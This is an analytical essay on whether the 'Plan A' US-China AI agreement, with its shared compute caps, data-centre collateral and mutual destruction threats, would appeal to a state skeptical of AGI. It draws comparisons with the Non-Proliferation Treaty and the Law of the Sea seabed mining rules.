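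China is the weaker party in the scenario. In a passage of the plan quoted in the critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the United States has a significant lead in capabilities in 2029 and an advantage in computing power "which will compound the lead". China would receive very little later compensation and would mainly get the chance to catch up. AI companies would publish almost everything about how they train their models, and Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that letting other countries reach the frontier is one of the plan's aims. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips and raise a shared ceiling on capabilities at the same rate. He says an "enforced tie" would suit China because it is losing the race.

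Other countries would get data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of future wealth. Alexander calls this "a nice gesture" that isn't strictly necessary, because no other country could do much with AI by itself. In the scenario, China gets parity because it could wreck the agreement, while these other countries depend on generosity. A skeptical state that let its own AI program decay would lose leverage like China's and come to depend more on generosity too.

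The plan also includes collateral. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep running. If either side broke the agreement, the other would stop the messages and destroy the data centres.

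### Would either side accept it?

*AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* objects that Washington would reject the concessions most likely to attract China, while Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American advantage as containment. The plan's figures, as reported by Forethought, give some idea of the size of the concession. The United States' share of the world's computing power would fall from 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040, while China's would rise from 8% to 20% and the rest of the world's from 12% to 45%. China's share of the two countries' combined total would rise from 9% to 36%.

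If control followed computing power, China would gain 4.9 from that shift in the payoff table's dangerous world, and the United States would lose the same amount. A skeptical China that gives that world a 5% chance would value the gain at 0.25, while a convinced United States that gives it a 50% chance would value the loss at 2.5. Control therefore fails the tenfold test badly, and a skeptical China should prefer cash.

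The United States might still accept. In the dangerous world, it would do better under the plan (12.2) than in a race (10.7), because avoiding catastrophe is worth more to it than the lost share. In the safe world, it would do worse under the plan (13.5) than in a race (18.4). Its decision should therefore depend largely on how dangerous it thinks AGI is.

Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms suggests that a leader that fears disaster might let its rival catch up even without a deal. In the model's restrained outcome, the leader stops once it is a certain distance ahead of safety research, while the follower keeps going until it catches up. But secrecy makes this restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a larger lead before anyone responds. Plan A's requirement for open research would help with that problem.

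A skeptical state has its own reasons to refuse. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a survey of responses that is broadly friendly to the plan, says that anyone who doubts superintelligence is coming soon should oppose anything like it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that because China leads in batteries, drones, industrial robots and much else, it may see no need for such an invasive agreement even if the danger is real. One of the plan's writers replied that this lead would weaken China's motive for a deal but strengthen America's, because whoever is falling behind has more reason to want one. That is fair, but it doesn't apply to a state that is falling behind and doesn't think that matters. Under Plan A, such a state would also have to accept far more than a training cap, including foreign auditors in its data centres and a rival able to destroy much of its economy.

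The critique's other main objection is that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode, the American president and Xi Jinping bargain, threaten and shout at each other over a new training method until Xi agrees to ban it. The plan describes the outcome as a majority of nations "weighted by bargaining clout". The author replied that he would welcome a better procedure, and that even this loose arrangement would improve on the present. But a rule based on clout offers a weaker party very little insurance.

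### Would the collateral protect a skeptic?

The plan insures the weaker party mainly while the agreement lasts, because that party's gains in computing power would vanish if the agreement collapsed. Kokotajlo wants this, so that a breakdown would return everyone roughly to where they were before the deal. Forethought explains that chips held in secure storage, in the old proportions, would survive while the others were destroyed. China's computing power would then fall from about half of America's to about a tenth. China would keep what it had learned from the published research, so it would still be better off than a skeptic would be if the believer cheated during an ordinary pause.

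The skeptic would also have to carry out the destruction, and Forethought doubts that even a convinced state would. The country that pressed the button would lose its own data centres in return, and to prevent a quick recovery, both sides would have to destroy chip factories and robots too. The system is stable only if both governments firmly believe that a fast, uncontrolled leap in AI is intolerable, and a state that doubts AGI does not believe this. On a scale where everything the state values apart from control is worth 1, answering a breakout is worth 5.2 in the dangerous world. A state that gives that world a 5% probability would therefore sacrifice at most 0.26 to answer one. The loss of most of its modern industry could easily exceed that. Proof of cheating might raise its estimate to 21%, as in the earlier example, and quadruple what it would sacrifice, but the state would have to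 change its mind quickly.

The skeptic might have only days to respond to an uncontrolled leap in AI. Forethought calculates that the computing power built up under the plan would make such a leap 25 times faster by 2033 and about 600 times faster by 2040, so a leap that would have taken a year could take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems decide whether to strike, but a government that distrusts talk of AGI is unlikely to approve that. Forethought leans towards starting with a halt on new chips and data centres while software improves slowly. That would suit the skeptic better, because the skeptic would have more time to respond and less to destroy.

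A skeptic that used little AI would lose less from mutual destruction, which would make its threat more credible. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* presents this as a danger. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China might trigger the destruction to gain an advantage, and an American government that foresaw this would refuse to put its data centres at risk. The paper adds that nuclear powers can see missiles on radar, whereas experts might disagree for some time about whether a rival's AI had crossed the line.

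### Promises of access to a technology

Article V of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is an early promise to share a technology with states that had given it up. Engineers at the time hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons would receive any such benefits without discrimination, at a price that excluded research and development costs. A later agreement was to settle the details.

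The parties never concluded that agreement, and no state received an explosion under Article V. The United States and the Soviet Union carried out around 150 peaceful explosions but found them rarely worth the radioactive contamination and public opposition. In 2000 the treaty's members agreed to interpret Article V in light of the 1996 test ban treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions.

The states that gave up nuclear weapons lost little when this promise lapsed, because the explosions had little value. A skeptic might lose more if its insurance covered the wrong product. For example, a right to use the believer's chatbots would help little if the decisive system ran laboratories or weapons. The price rule is worth copying, because development makes up much of the cost of frontier AI and running a finished model for one more user is comparatively cheap.

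The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea set out a more practical method. Poorer countries feared that industrial ones would take the metals on the deep ocean floor before anyone else had the technology to reach them. Any company applying to mine there would have to survey an area large enough for two mines and divide it into two parts of equal estimated value. The International Seabed Authority, which governs mining there, would choose one part and reserve it for developing countries or for its own mining company. The applicant would know far more about the site than the Authority, but would have good reason to divide it fairly because it wouldn't know which part it would keep.

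The convention also required mining companies to sell their technology to the authority's company on fair terms if the authority's company couldn't buy it elsewhere. Industrial countries objected to this and other mining rules, and most refused to ratify. In 1994, before any mining had begun, a new agreement removed the requirement. The authority's company and developing countries would have to look for technology on the open market or through joint ventures. If that failed, they had only a general promise of cooperation.

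The reserved sites survived, and Nauru, Tonga, China and others have since sponsored companies to explore them. The authority already controls a reserved site, whereas the transfer of technology depended on companies handing over their know-how later, and the states behind those companies had enough leverage to cancel the transfer.

A skeptic could ask the believer to divide its data centres into two equal groups and let the skeptic choose which one to host or jointly control. That would protect the skeptic if the believer knew which sites mattered most, but not if the believer later built better sites elsewhere. The international rules for seabed mining have a similar gap, because the United States never joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. In 2025 the Canadian parent of Nauru's contractor applied for permission to mine under American law instead.
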